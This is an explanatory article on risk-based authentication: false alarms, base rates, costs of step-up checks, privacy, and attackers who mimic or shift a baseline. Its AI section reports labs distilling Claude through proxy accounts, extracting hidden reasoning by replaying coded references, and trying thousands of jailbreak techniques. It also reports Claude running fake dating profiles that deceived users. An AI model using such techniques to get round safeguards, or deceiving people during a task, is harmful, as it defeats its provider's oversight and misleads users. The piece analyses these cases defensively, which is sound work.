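Activity from an unusual location is often harmless when the behaviour is normal. *Cry Wolf* (2020), a dataset for studying how security analysts judge alarms, draws its scenarios from real impossible-travel alerts at a university. It has 19 true alarms. The false alarms include 21 journeys that were barely possible, 12 logins through servers or hosting services, 8 from mobile devices and 7 through VPNs. The dataset is meant for experiments, so these counts don't show how common each cause is.

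An attacker can bypass the login altogether. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 breach of the customer support system at Okta, a company that manages logins. The attackers found session tokens in files that customers had uploaded. These tokens are codes that show a website that a browser has already logged in, and the attackers used them to take over those customers' sessions. A service that checks context only at login would not detect such a takeover.

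Amazon's remotely operated laptop in Arizona behaved oddly from a usual location. Its address was right, but its keystrokes arrived too late. Amazon also looks at the work itself. Its security chief told Kell that the North Korean workers write noticeably worse code in the office than remotely. Such a difference may mean someone else does the remote work.

When the location and behaviour are both usual, the checks have nothing to flag. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) tested a set of rules that missed nine of the attacker sessions, or 22 per cent. That rate is only a rough guide because there were so few sessions. The researchers suspected that some attackers had chosen locations to match the victim's.

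### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives a million logins with correct passwords, and attackers make 100 of them. A location check catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate logins. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. In general, if b is the share of logins that are attacks, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

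bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

People who look only at T and F tend to overestimate this share, an error called the *base-rate fallacy*. Stefan Axelsson warned about it in a 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers still make it. He mentions a test dataset in which 40 per cent of the examples were attacks. On such data, 98 per cent of this location check's alarms would be real.

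Erbacher also objects to measuring checks by accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. A check that never flags anything catches nobody, yet it is right 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with about 99.0 per cent for the location check.

Real attacks may be rarer still. Telenor's security team detected 87 takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins, or about seven per million. The true number was probably higher, but at the detected rate, only about one in 1,500 of the location check's alarms would be real.

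The service could add a device check with the same error rates and act only when both checks flag a login. If their errors are independent, the device check also flags 95 per cent of the 95 attacks and 1 per cent of the 9,999 false alarms. If the same events often trigger both checks, it might instead flag 30 per cent of those false alarms. The last column uses Erbacher's figure of 12 alarms per analyst per hour.

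| Rule | Attacks flagged | Legitimate logins flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 |
| Both checks, independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% | 16 |
| Both checks, 30% overlap in false alarms | 90 | 3,000 | 2.9% | 257 |

Requiring both checks to flag a login lets about five more attacks through. If the service instead acted when either check flagged a login, it would catch nearly every attack, but it would also raise almost 20,000 false alarms if the two checks' errors were independent.

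### Why location and device alarms come together

A business trip can change an employee's network, country and working hours, and also their device if they take a travel laptop. Someone who returns to a website after six months may likewise have both a new phone and a new internet provider.

*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that scores the risk of access to cloud services, and found that legitimate international travel caused about 38 per cent of the system's false positives. The unfamiliar country and the poor reputation of the foreign IP address both raised the risk score.

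A points system can count one cause several times. Haque and colleagues' system adds 0.2 points for a new country, 0.4 for impossible travel and 0.1 for a VPN. An employee who turns on a VPN with a foreign exit can trigger all three and score 0.7, more than twice the 0.3 added for a device the account has never used.

The overlap determines how much a second alarm is worth. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by

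(chance of the alarm in an attack) / (chance of the alarm in a legitimate login)

Before any check, the odds are about 1 to 10,000. The location alarm multiplies them by 0.95/0.01 = 95, and the device alarm multiplies them by another 95 if the errors are independent. With the 30 per cent overlap, the device alarm multiplies them by only 0.95/0.30 = 3.2. The Freeman score multiplies ratios in the same way, so it also overstates the risk when features change together. An operator can measure the overlap by counting how many of the location check's known false alarms the device check also flags.

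Combining different kinds of evidence can still help. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked alerts from one company network and four test networks. Severity alone gave an average ranking score of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The best other single criterion reached 0.87. A combination of five criteria, including how rare an alert was and how many different rules had flagged the same machine or user, reached 0.92.

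Counting how many different rules were triggered worked because a harmless change usually triggers only one or a few, while an attack with several steps triggers more. But those alerts came from network and computer monitoring, and in login data a single trip can trigger several rules. An operator should therefore group rules that share a cause before counting them.

Companies that sell impossible-travel checks also advise against relying on them alone. Ping Identity says in *Impossible Travel 101* that these alerts are not reliable enough to use without other evidence. In Auth0's *Reliability of impossible travel risk assessment*, a customer asks for the expected false positive rate, and the company replies that its engineers don't have that figure.

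### Weighing a signal by how hard it is to fake

When location and behaviour disagree, one matches the user's history and the other doesn't. How much the match counts as evidence depends on how easily an attacker could have produced it.

Suppose a check compares the device's time zone with the claimed location, and 95 per cent of legitimate users pass. If only 5 per cent of attackers change the setting to match, a legitimate login is 19 times as likely to pass as an attack. Once every attacker changes it, the ratio falls to 0.95, and passing is almost no evidence that a login is legitimate. A weight calculated from past attacks can therefore become wrong as soon as attackers adapt.

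When a customer logs in from Singapore on a familiar laptop, the bank's confidence should depend on how it recognises the laptop. A thief could copy the text that the browser sends to identify itself. But if the laptop signs the login with a key that never leaves its hardware, a thief would need the laptop itself or control of it, so the bank has good reason to believe the customer is travelling.

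When a login comes from the customer's usual city, say Oslo, but the behaviour is odd, the bank should check what evidence places the user there. An attacker can get an Oslo IP address just by paying for a proxy, so the address should do little to offset an unfamiliar device and a new payee. A short signal delay measured through the user's browser is stronger evidence, but it does not rule out an attacker controlling a computer in Oslo from elsewhere.

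At Telenor, Wiefling and colleagues gave the exact IP address a weight of 0.6, the network operator 0.3 and the country 0.1. Values that are harder to fake have higher weights. An attacker can match the country with any Norwegian VPN server, but can match the exact address only by using the victim's own connection or one that shares its address.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Cost if the user is legitimate | Cost if the user is a thief |
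|---|---|---|
| Log the event | None for the user; some analyst time | Full access until someone acts |
| Ask for a step-up check | A delay, or a lockout if the user cannot pass | Full access if the thief passes |
| Limit the session | Some functions are unavailable | Access to whatever remains open |
| Block | No access | None from this attempt |

Khadka and Das (2026), in *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication*, compare three responses by their expected cost. Let p be the probability that the user is a thief, L the loss from admitting a thief, B the cost of turning away a legitimate user, C the cost of asking for a step-up check, and ρ the probability that this check gives the right result. The costs are:

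- Admit: pL
- Block: (1 − p)B
- Step-up check: C + (1 − ρ)[pL + (1 − p)B]

Suppose L is $1,000, B is $20, C is $0.50 and ρ is 0.95. Admitting the user is then cheapest when p is below about 0.16 per cent, and blocking is cheapest when p is above about 27 per cent. Between those values, the service should ask for a step-up check.

With these costs, a location alarm alone (0.9 per cent) justifies a step-up check. Two independent alarms (47 per cent) justify blocking the login, but two overlapping alarms (2.9 per cent) justify only a step-up check. An operator who wrongly assumes the alarms are independent would block 3,000 legitimate logins, at a cost of $60,000. Step-up checks for the same group of logins would cost about $9,000, including the cost of the few thieves who pass and the legitimate users who fail.

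Khadka and Das have not yet tested the model on real transactions, and they acknowledge that its costs and probabilities are hard to estimate. They suggest measuring, for example, how many customers give up when a service asks for more proof. The formula uses the same ρ for thieves and legitimate users, although its value may differ between them. The full model adds a term for the personal data a step-up check exposes, and a penalty for rare but very large losses, which an average can hide.

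Step-up checks work well against many attackers. Wiefling and colleagues cite a Google study in which risk-based authentication blocked 99.99 per cent of automated takeover attempts and 92 per cent of phishing attacks. But a determined attacker can exploit the person who has to respond to the check. Alnour and colleagues describe the 2022 Uber breach, in which an attacker with a contractor's password kept triggering approval requests until the contractor accepted one.

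A stronger check can sometimes do more harm than good. Alnour and colleagues give the example of a doctor who logs in from an ambulance over unsecured Wi-Fi. An extra step could delay treatment, so they propose admitting the doctor but limiting the session. The doctor can still open the patient's profile, order tests and adjust the care plan, but cannot manage appointments or print reports.

The software sorts operations into must-have, nice-to-have and optional, then finds sets of restrictions that reduce the risk with the least loss of function. An administrator chooses among these sets, and can choose in advance for recurring situations. In six scenarios from healthcare and industry, the method offered better trade-offs than standard role-based permissions in all six and attribute-based rules in five. The risks were estimated in a model, so the comparison doesn't measure how much harm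 the restrictions would prevent in a real attack. The restrictions also apply to everyone in the situation, because the system cannot distinguish a stolen session from a legitimate one.

Logging is the safest choice for a new check with unknown error rates. The detector Ghantasala and colleagues tested ranked attacks slightly worse than two simple methods did, so locking people out on its score alone would be hard to justify. Their design sends unusual activity it can't classify to experts for review.

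### Who bears the false alarms

Legitimate travel can trigger false alarms. The cloud-access framework reduced its false positive rate from 6.7 to 4.1 per cent, partly by letting employees announce trips in advance. It also scored automated software separately and set approved time windows for administrators who work at night. At 4.1 per cent, a million legitimate events would still produce 41,000 false alarms. A thief who already controls an account could also submit a travel notice before a foreign login, so the service should verify each notice separately.

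VPN users can trigger location alarms without travelling. Microsoft reduced its false positives partly by ignoring VPN addresses. A service that instead treats every VPN as suspicious may challenge many honest users. On *GuardSec* (2026), a fraud-checking website for African users, 23.4 per cent of recorded sessions came from addresses flagged as VPNs or proxies. Visitors to such a site may be unusually concerned about security, so the share among all internet users could be lower. Another 4.2 per cent of addresses had been reported for abuse, and most of these belonged to shared networks such as university campuses and cyber-cafés.

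People who use Tor, a network that hides a user's address by relaying traffic through several volunteers' computers, have an even harder time. The addresses where traffic leaves Tor are public, so a website can easily recognise and block them. A user's apparent country also often changes between visits, which makes it hard to establish a familiar location.

Internet providers that are short of IP addresses put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one, a practice especially common in Africa and parts of Asia. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed at Cloudflare, found that websites limited the number of requests from these shared addresses three times as often as from others. Yet on average 7 per cent of requests from shared addresses looked automated, compared with 13.1 per cent from other addresses. One abusive customer, or the combined traffic of many ordinary ones, can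 lead a website to restrict everyone behind the address.

The burden also depends on how often people use a service. At Telenor, people who logged in once a week or less faced a step-up check almost every time under strict settings. *What's in Score for Website Users* studied a small website whose users logged in 12 times on average. With most scoring methods, they faced no checks unless the system had to stop at least 98 per cent of targeted attackers. A bank or tax office that tests a check on its daily users will therefore underestimate how often it interrupts less frequent users.

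### What the checks cost in privacy

To recognise a user's habits, a service has to store them. The record may show where someone lives and works, when they travel and which devices they own. A step-up check can collect more, for instance when a service misjudges an adult's age and asks for an identity document.

In *Privacy Considerations for Risk-Based Authentication Systems*, Wiefling, Tolsdorf and Lo Iacono (2021) identify three dangers of collecting data for risk-based authentication. The service may use the data for another purpose, as has happened with phone numbers collected for two-factor authentication. It may hand the data to the authorities or an advertiser. A thief may also steal the data and use it to impersonate users on other websites, and those users would find it harder to change their home network or daily routine than a password.

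They then examined how much a service could remove from its login history without weakening the Freeman score. Two measures have no effect on the score:

- **Counting:** The service stores how often each combination of values occurred and deletes the order. This hides a user's movements, but an impossible-travel check needs the time of the last login, so a service that uses one must keep that too.
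- **Hashing:** The service replaces each address with a hash. The older type of IP address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a thief could hash them all and compare the results. To prevent this, the service adds a long secret value before hashing. It has to use the same secret for every user, because the score compares users with one another, so anyone who also steals the secret can recover the addresses.

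A service that hashes addresses must first extract the country and network operator, as Telenor did, because the hash reveals neither.

The researchers tested two stronger measures on 9,555 logins by 780 users of a university e-learning site. One was to set the last bits of each 32-bit IP address to zero. The system blocked 99.5 per cent of attackers before this change. The researchers required that this share not fall, and that the gap between attackers' and legitimate users' scores stay almost the same. Under these conditions, they could zero only three bits, which gives little anonymity because it merges each address with just seven neighbours. For targeted attackers, the share blocked did not fall until more than 14 bits were zeroed, but the gap in scores shrank much sooner.

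The other measure was *k-anonymity*, which here means adding invented logins until at least k users share every address. It did not reduce detection of VPN attackers even with six users per address, but two were enough to reduce detection of targeted attackers. Having six users per address also more than tripled the size of the login history.

Most of these users lived in one city and had similar addresses, so attackers from the same area are hard to distinguish. A service with more widely spread users might be able to remove more. The dataset was too small to test deleting old logins, but the later Telenor study put the minimum history at three to six months, depending on the attacker.

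Users in some countries can also demand that a service delete their data. A user who does this may lose the protection, because without their history the service can no longer tell which logins are unusual for them.

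## How AI companies check claimed region, age and profession

A login check compares the visitor with the account's owner. It can't detect an owner who gives false information from the start, because a new account has no accurate history for comparison. AI companies have this problem with three attributes: region, which determines whether some companies will serve a user at all; age, which determines which answers the user gets; and profession, which can determine how much help a model gives on a hazardous subject.

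### Region: 24,000 accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Enforcing this rule requires checking who owns a customer as well as where the customer is, because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would pass even a perfect location check.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI labs of evading this rule to copy Claude through *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

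The labs reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts and hide their customers' locations. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is only about 670 each, so Anthropic had to look for links between accounts:

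- **Timing and payment:** DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods.
- **Repeated prompts:** Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is harmless, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.
- **Request metadata:** Information attached to the requests led Anthropic to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.
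- **Outside events:** MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Timing, payments and prompts show that accounts work together, but they don't show who the accounts work for. A proxy service's accounts, for example, may share a payment card even if its customers have no connection to one another. Anthropic's case against a particular lab therefore depends mostly on the metadata, which it has not published, and on what it calls corroboration from industry partners.

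### The replies, and what outsiders can check

The US government has repeated the accusation several times. In April 2026 the White House accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu).

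Some of the advisory's details fail a consistency check. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so at least some of the advisory's dates must be wrong. The advisory also says Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's description of Moonshot's campaign that month names only Anthropic's Opus models. Neither problem refutes the main accusation, but outsiders can't resolve them without the underlying records.

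The accused companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded.

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce had already given a fuller answer in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many US companies also distil Chinese models. It also pointed out how soon Chinese models follow American ones, apparently as evidence of independent work. That argument is weak if Anthropic is right that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day.

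How much the labs gained is also disputed. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told the German broadcaster DW that much of the success of Moonshot's Kimi model came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

### Larger campaigns and better disguises

In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known attack of this kind on Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised Alibaba's count to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment on either occasion. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) carried the second report.

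Dividing Anthropic's figures by the number of accounts and days shows how ordinary many of the accounts could look:

| Activity in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 13 |
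| Moonshot, ten days of relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily exceed 26 exchanges a day, so a limit strict enough to catch most of these accounts would also catch many paying customers.

Alibaba also hid some of the signals that had exposed DeepSeek. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second one. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a proven link between two accounts doesn't show that they serve the same lab.

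Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, shown them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Most of the accounts it used appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Only the customer's identity was false, and the requests came from real people doing real work. This made the relay harder to recognise by its prompts, which would not have had the repetitive structure of the February prompts.

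Some labs also misused the conversation history. Claude returns a coded reference instead of its full reasoning so that competitors can't train on that reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, replayed them in new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into text. Attackers also commonly edit the messages that come before Claude's reasoning to make Claude reveal it. Anthropic has blocked such edits for new API accounts, starting with Fable 5.1.

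The main new measure for checking region is a step-up check. Anthropic's systems can require users to verify their identity when an account seems to operate from an unsupported country or to resell access. Anthropic bans accounts that fail.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, new defences had cut harvested data by around 90 to 99 per cent. But Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognises, so if a lab moved to accounts that Anthropic hasn't linked to it, that would also look like a reduction.

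Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent for the classifiers that detect extraction. If that rate applies to single requests, the classifiers block fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate requests, and Anthropic may still charge the customer for them. The rate doesn't cover identity checks, so it doesn't measure how many honest users have to show a document because of their apparent location.

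The US agencies recommend measures that could be harder on honest customers. They advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for heavy use relative to the subscription. A startup testing a new product might do both in its first week. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A wrongly flagged customer would get worse answers without being told, and so would not know to appeal.

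### Age: habits beside a stated birth date

ChatGPT asks new users for their date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the stated age, how long the account has existed, the hours when the user is active, and how use changes over time. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of the user's conversations.

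If the model predicts that the user may be under 18, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens. This version limits graphic violence, dangerous challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. OpenAI also applies this version when it is unsure of the user's age or has too little information, as it will with many new accounts.

An adult can leave the teen version by proving their age to Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

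Age prediction compares users with other people of a certain age, whereas a login baseline compares them with their own past. Many adults will resemble teenagers. A teacher may ask about homework every afternoon, and a university student may keep the same hours as a pupil in the last year of school. People do not change their habits on their eighteenth birthday, so the model is likely to make most of its errors among users slightly older or younger than 18. A child can avoid detection by using a parent's account, which is older and has an adult's history.

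OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction is not perfect, but neither page gives the rate at which it misses minors or wrongly flags adults. Both rates matter. Suppose 100,000 of a million accounts belong to minors, and the model flags 90 per cent of the minors and 5 per cent of the adults. It then misses 10,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults, who make up a third of everyone in the teen version. False alarms are a far larger share of the alerts from a typical login check, because intruders are much rarer than minors.

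A single accuracy figure would hide this trade-off, as it does for login checks. In the example above, treating every user as an adult would be 90 per cent accurate. A reader commenting on Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* asked how many prompts the model needs to reach 95 per cent accuracy, which the reader described as a voluntary UK benchmark.

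The article objects that the system gathers ever more information about how people use ChatGPT, ostensibly to protect teenagers but also to improve the model. It also objects that OpenAI describes Persona's check as fast and simple without plainly calling it biometric or facial recognition.

OpenAI says that it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, never the selfie or document, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days. Users can email OpenAI to object to the age prediction. The help page describes only one way to switch the prediction off, which is to verify with Persona, so an adult who doesn't want OpenAI to analyse their habits has to show another company their face or a document.

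The January announcement promised that wrongly classified users would always have a quick way to restore full access, but the help page now says that the availability of age verification varies by account. Adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction moved them out of the adult version. Others have to check whether their settings offer the option.

### Profession: "I am a doctor"

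A person who asks a chatbot about lethal drug doses may add that they are a doctor. People who expect a refusal have the strongest reason to make this claim. Suppose that 30 per cent of honest doctors mention their job when they ask, and 60 per cent of people with harmful plans claim to be doctors. The claim then halves the odds that the person is an honest doctor rather than someone with harmful plans. These numbers are invented, but a model is right to treat the claim as reassuring only if honest doctors are more likely to make it than people with harmful plans.

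An attacker can also try different professions, cover stories and wordings until one works, then reuse it. Anthropic describes similar trial and error by an unnamed lab, which sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the lab then used the few successful techniques in a larger attack.

A conversation does not always contain evidence against a false story. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was deceiving its users for money. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

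Behaviour over weeks gives companies more evidence of a user's profession. Someone whose questions show detailed knowledge of toxicology probably has some training in it, but they could use that training for good or harm. Anthropic's September report includes biology cases in which users were researching new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had possible military or other harmful uses. In many of these cases, the user could truthfully have claimed to be a scientist.

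Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through trusted-user programmes. It would widen access for users whose accounts and institutions it has checked, but would keep records of what they do and still filter the most dangerous content. State-linked researchers abused arrangements under which Anthropic retains no data, so a legitimate laboratory that wants this access may have to give up some confidentiality.

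Security research raises the same problem, because defenders and criminals look for the same flaws. Programmes for security researchers let a company check each researcher once instead of judging every request, but they also attract fraud. In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for security-research programmes, educational accounts and startups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

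A genuine professional record can also mislead. One criminal in Anthropic's September report claimed that two companies he had broken into and extorted had paid him *bug bounties* (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000. A programme that accepted bounty payments as proof of good character would have admitted him. Other members of the same criminal group used a stolen access key for an AI service for about three weeks. Anyone who steals a verified researcher's key also gets the researcher's privileges.

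A programme can avoid part of this problem by verifying permission instead of profession. If a researcher wants help testing a company's network, the AI provider can ask that company whether it ordered the test. The researcher doesn't control the company's answer. This check would be slow, and it doesn't suit researchers who study widely used software without a contract.

Strict checks at one provider may also send attackers to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival lab's top model, which they considered less well protected.

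### What each check can establish

| | Region | Age | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The customer is in a permitted country and has no excluded owner | The user is at least 18 | The user's job justifies a hazardous request |
| What behaviour can reveal | Accounts that work together | Habits typical of teenagers | Expertise, but rarely purpose |
| Stronger evidence | Identity documents and ownership records | A selfie or identity document | Confirmation from an employer or the owner of the system under test |
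| Result of a wrong flag | An identity check, and a ban if the user fails it | The teen version until the user proves their age | A refusal, or limited access until a programme admits the user |

A wrong flag does the least harm when it concerns age, because the account keeps working and most adults can correct the error with a selfie. A wrong flag for region can do much more harm, since a user without an acceptable document loses the account, and a company whose access key was stolen may have its own account banned because of the thief's traffic.

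Identity documents have the same limit for all three attributes, because they describe the person who shows them, who may not be the person who later uses the account. A resident of Japan could verify an account with a real passport and rent it to a lab in China, much as Americans hosted laptops for North Korean workers. A parent could verify their age and then let a child use ChatGPT. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they pass the check, so it would no longer notice the child's habits.

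## Attackers who imitate the baseline or shift it

A behavioural baseline protects an account only while an intruder's activity looks different from the owner's. An intruder can copy the owner's habits, or can act slightly oddly for so long that the system comes to treat odd activity as normal.

### Stolen profiles

To imitate an account's owner, an attacker needs information about them, which criminals sell. In *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, Campobasso and Allodi (2020) studied an invite-only Russian market, which they left unnamed to avoid retaliation. It offered about 262,000 profiles of internet users around the world. The market got its data from an *infostealer*, malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and details of the browser and device. Buyers received software that presented the victim's details to websites and could route traffic through a proxy near the victim.

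The Freeman score shows why this works. With the invented shares used earlier, a thief on a foreign network with an unfamiliar browser scores 50. Copying the victim's browser replaces that feature's ratio of 10 with 0.105, and the score falls to about 0.5. If the thief also finds a proxy on the victim's home network, the score falls to 0.0023, the same as the owner's.

A profile can also defeat the step-up check. The average profile contained data for about 31 online services, often including email, so a buyer might be able to read a code that the bank emails to the victim.

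Half the profiles cost $5 or less, and the most expensive cost $96. Only 4.3 per cent included a *fingerprint* (the fonts, plugins, language and other details that together identify a browser) taken directly from the victim's device. For the rest, the market offered to construct one from other stolen data. Each genuine fingerprint added about $1 to the price, while access to a cryptocurrency account added about $10. Perhaps constructed fingerprints were good enough for most websites, or perhaps buyers cared more about what they could steal than about how closely they could imitate the victim's browser.

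Campobasso and Allodi bought no profiles, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how often a profile gets past a login check. They cite an earlier study in which attacks using profile data from phishing pages were 40 times more likely to succeed than attacks using leaked passwords. Some of that gap is probably because leaked passwords may be years old.

### Genesis Market and its successors

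Genesis Market sold the same kind of package. Europol's *Takedown of notorious hacker marketplace selling your identity to criminals* (2023) reports that it listed the identities of more than two million people when police from 17 countries shut it down in April 2023 and arrested 119 people. Buyers got a browser that imitated the victim's, and the market notified them whenever the victim changed a password. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Genesis Market Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports over 80 million stolen credentials from more than 1.5 million computers.

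A copy of Genesis Market stayed online because its servers were in a country the police could not reach. The Record's *Suspicion stalks Genesis Market’s competitors following FBI takedown* (2023) reported that many criminals avoided the copy, fearing that the FBI now ran it. The main rival, Russian Market, listed nothing new for a week, but by mid-May it had about 15 per cent more listings than before the raid. An analyst told The Record that nobody could say whether these included data that would otherwise have gone to Genesis. Russian Market also sold raw infostealer output, which took more skill to use than a Genesis profile.

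The supply of stolen data has been harder to cut. One infostealer, Lumma, accounted for nearly 92 per cent of the credential alerts from Russian Market in late 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Acreed Emerges as Dominant Infostealer Threat Following Lumma Takedown* (2025). After police disrupted Lumma in May 2025, another infostealer, Acreed, took the lead. The security company Rapid7 counted over 180,000 infostealer logs for sale on Russian Market in the first half of that year.

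In June 2026, a police operation against the infostealer StealC and two other kinds of malware recovered 27 million stolen data sets, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues*. Police targeted StealC again in November, according to Zorz's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) found that criminal markets now close sooner than they used to, but replacements appear quickly.

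If a victim changes a password on an infected computer, the malware may steal the new one too, so Europol advises removing the malware first. A service that detects a stolen profile faces the same problem, because a password reset does not remove the malware.

### Mimicry

The operators of the Russian market also watched for unusual behaviour. Campobasso and Allodi collected their data with software that at first browsed the site around the clock, and the operators banned two of their eleven accounts. The researchers cut the browsing to about six hours a day and lost three more accounts. They then made the software pause and take breaks as a person would, and kept the remaining six.

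In what security researchers call *mimicry*, the attacker keeps the goal but changes the activity until it looks normal. Wagner and Soto described it in 2002 in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. They studied a detector that monitors a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for things like opening a file. The detector learns which short sequences of calls are normal and flags unfamiliar ones. Wagner and Soto found a version of a real attack on a file server that added harmless calls so that every short sequence was familiar, and the attack still did its damage.

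Newer detectors take in much more context. Some build a *provenance graph*, a record of which programs started which others and what files and network connections each one used. Goyal and colleagues tested several of these detectors in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023). They kept the attack's own steps unchanged but surrounded them with ordinary activity, and evaded detection every time on public datasets.

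Both kinds of detector reduce a large amount of activity to a summary, so an attacker only has to make the summary look normal. A check on a step the attack requires is harder to evade this way. For example, a thief can browse a bank's website exactly as the customer does, but must eventually send money to an account the customer has never paid.

### Synthetic typing and mouse movement

Campobasso and Allodi list typing speed and mouse movement among the features that are hard to reproduce. But the market's malware recorded keystrokes, and its software supplied cookies containing data about the victim's behaviour. The cookies had no measurable effect on a profile's price, which suggests that buyers did not depend on them.

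A website can reject an exact replay of a victim's recorded mouse movements, because people do not move a mouse in exactly the same way twice. An AI model that generates new movements in the victim's style would get past that test.

How well this works against real checks is uncertain. Biometric Update's *Europol IOCTA cybercrime report reveals growing use of AI models* reports Europol's claim that criminals can use AI to create fake digital fingerprints and bypass two-factor authentication. The claim does not show how often generated typing or mouse movement would pass a behavioural check.

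Xu and Li's classifiers don't answer this question either, because they only distinguish people from software, whereas a thief needs software that resembles one particular customer. A fair test would be to train a generator on recordings of that customer, then measure how often its output passes a check against the customer's baseline, with the threshold set so that the real customer usually passes.

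### Moving a baseline slowly

An attacker who cannot imitate the baseline may be able to move it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a simple detector that represents normal activity by its centre c, the average of past events. The detector accepts a new event x if it lies within a radius r of the centre,

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

and then includes x in the average. The danger is that every accepted event helps to decide what the detector will accept next.

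Suppose an account downloads an average of 100 files per session, and a detector that has learned from 100 sessions accepts any session within r = 20 files of the average. A thief who wants to download 180 files at once must first raise the average to 160, a shift of 60 files, or 3r. Kloft and Laskov proved that the fastest way to move the average is to stay exactly at the limit each time, so the thief starts with 120 files and downloads slightly more in each later session.

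How long this takes depends on what the detector remembers. If it keeps a fixed window of n events, each hostile event moves the centre by r/n, and i of them move it by

r × i/n

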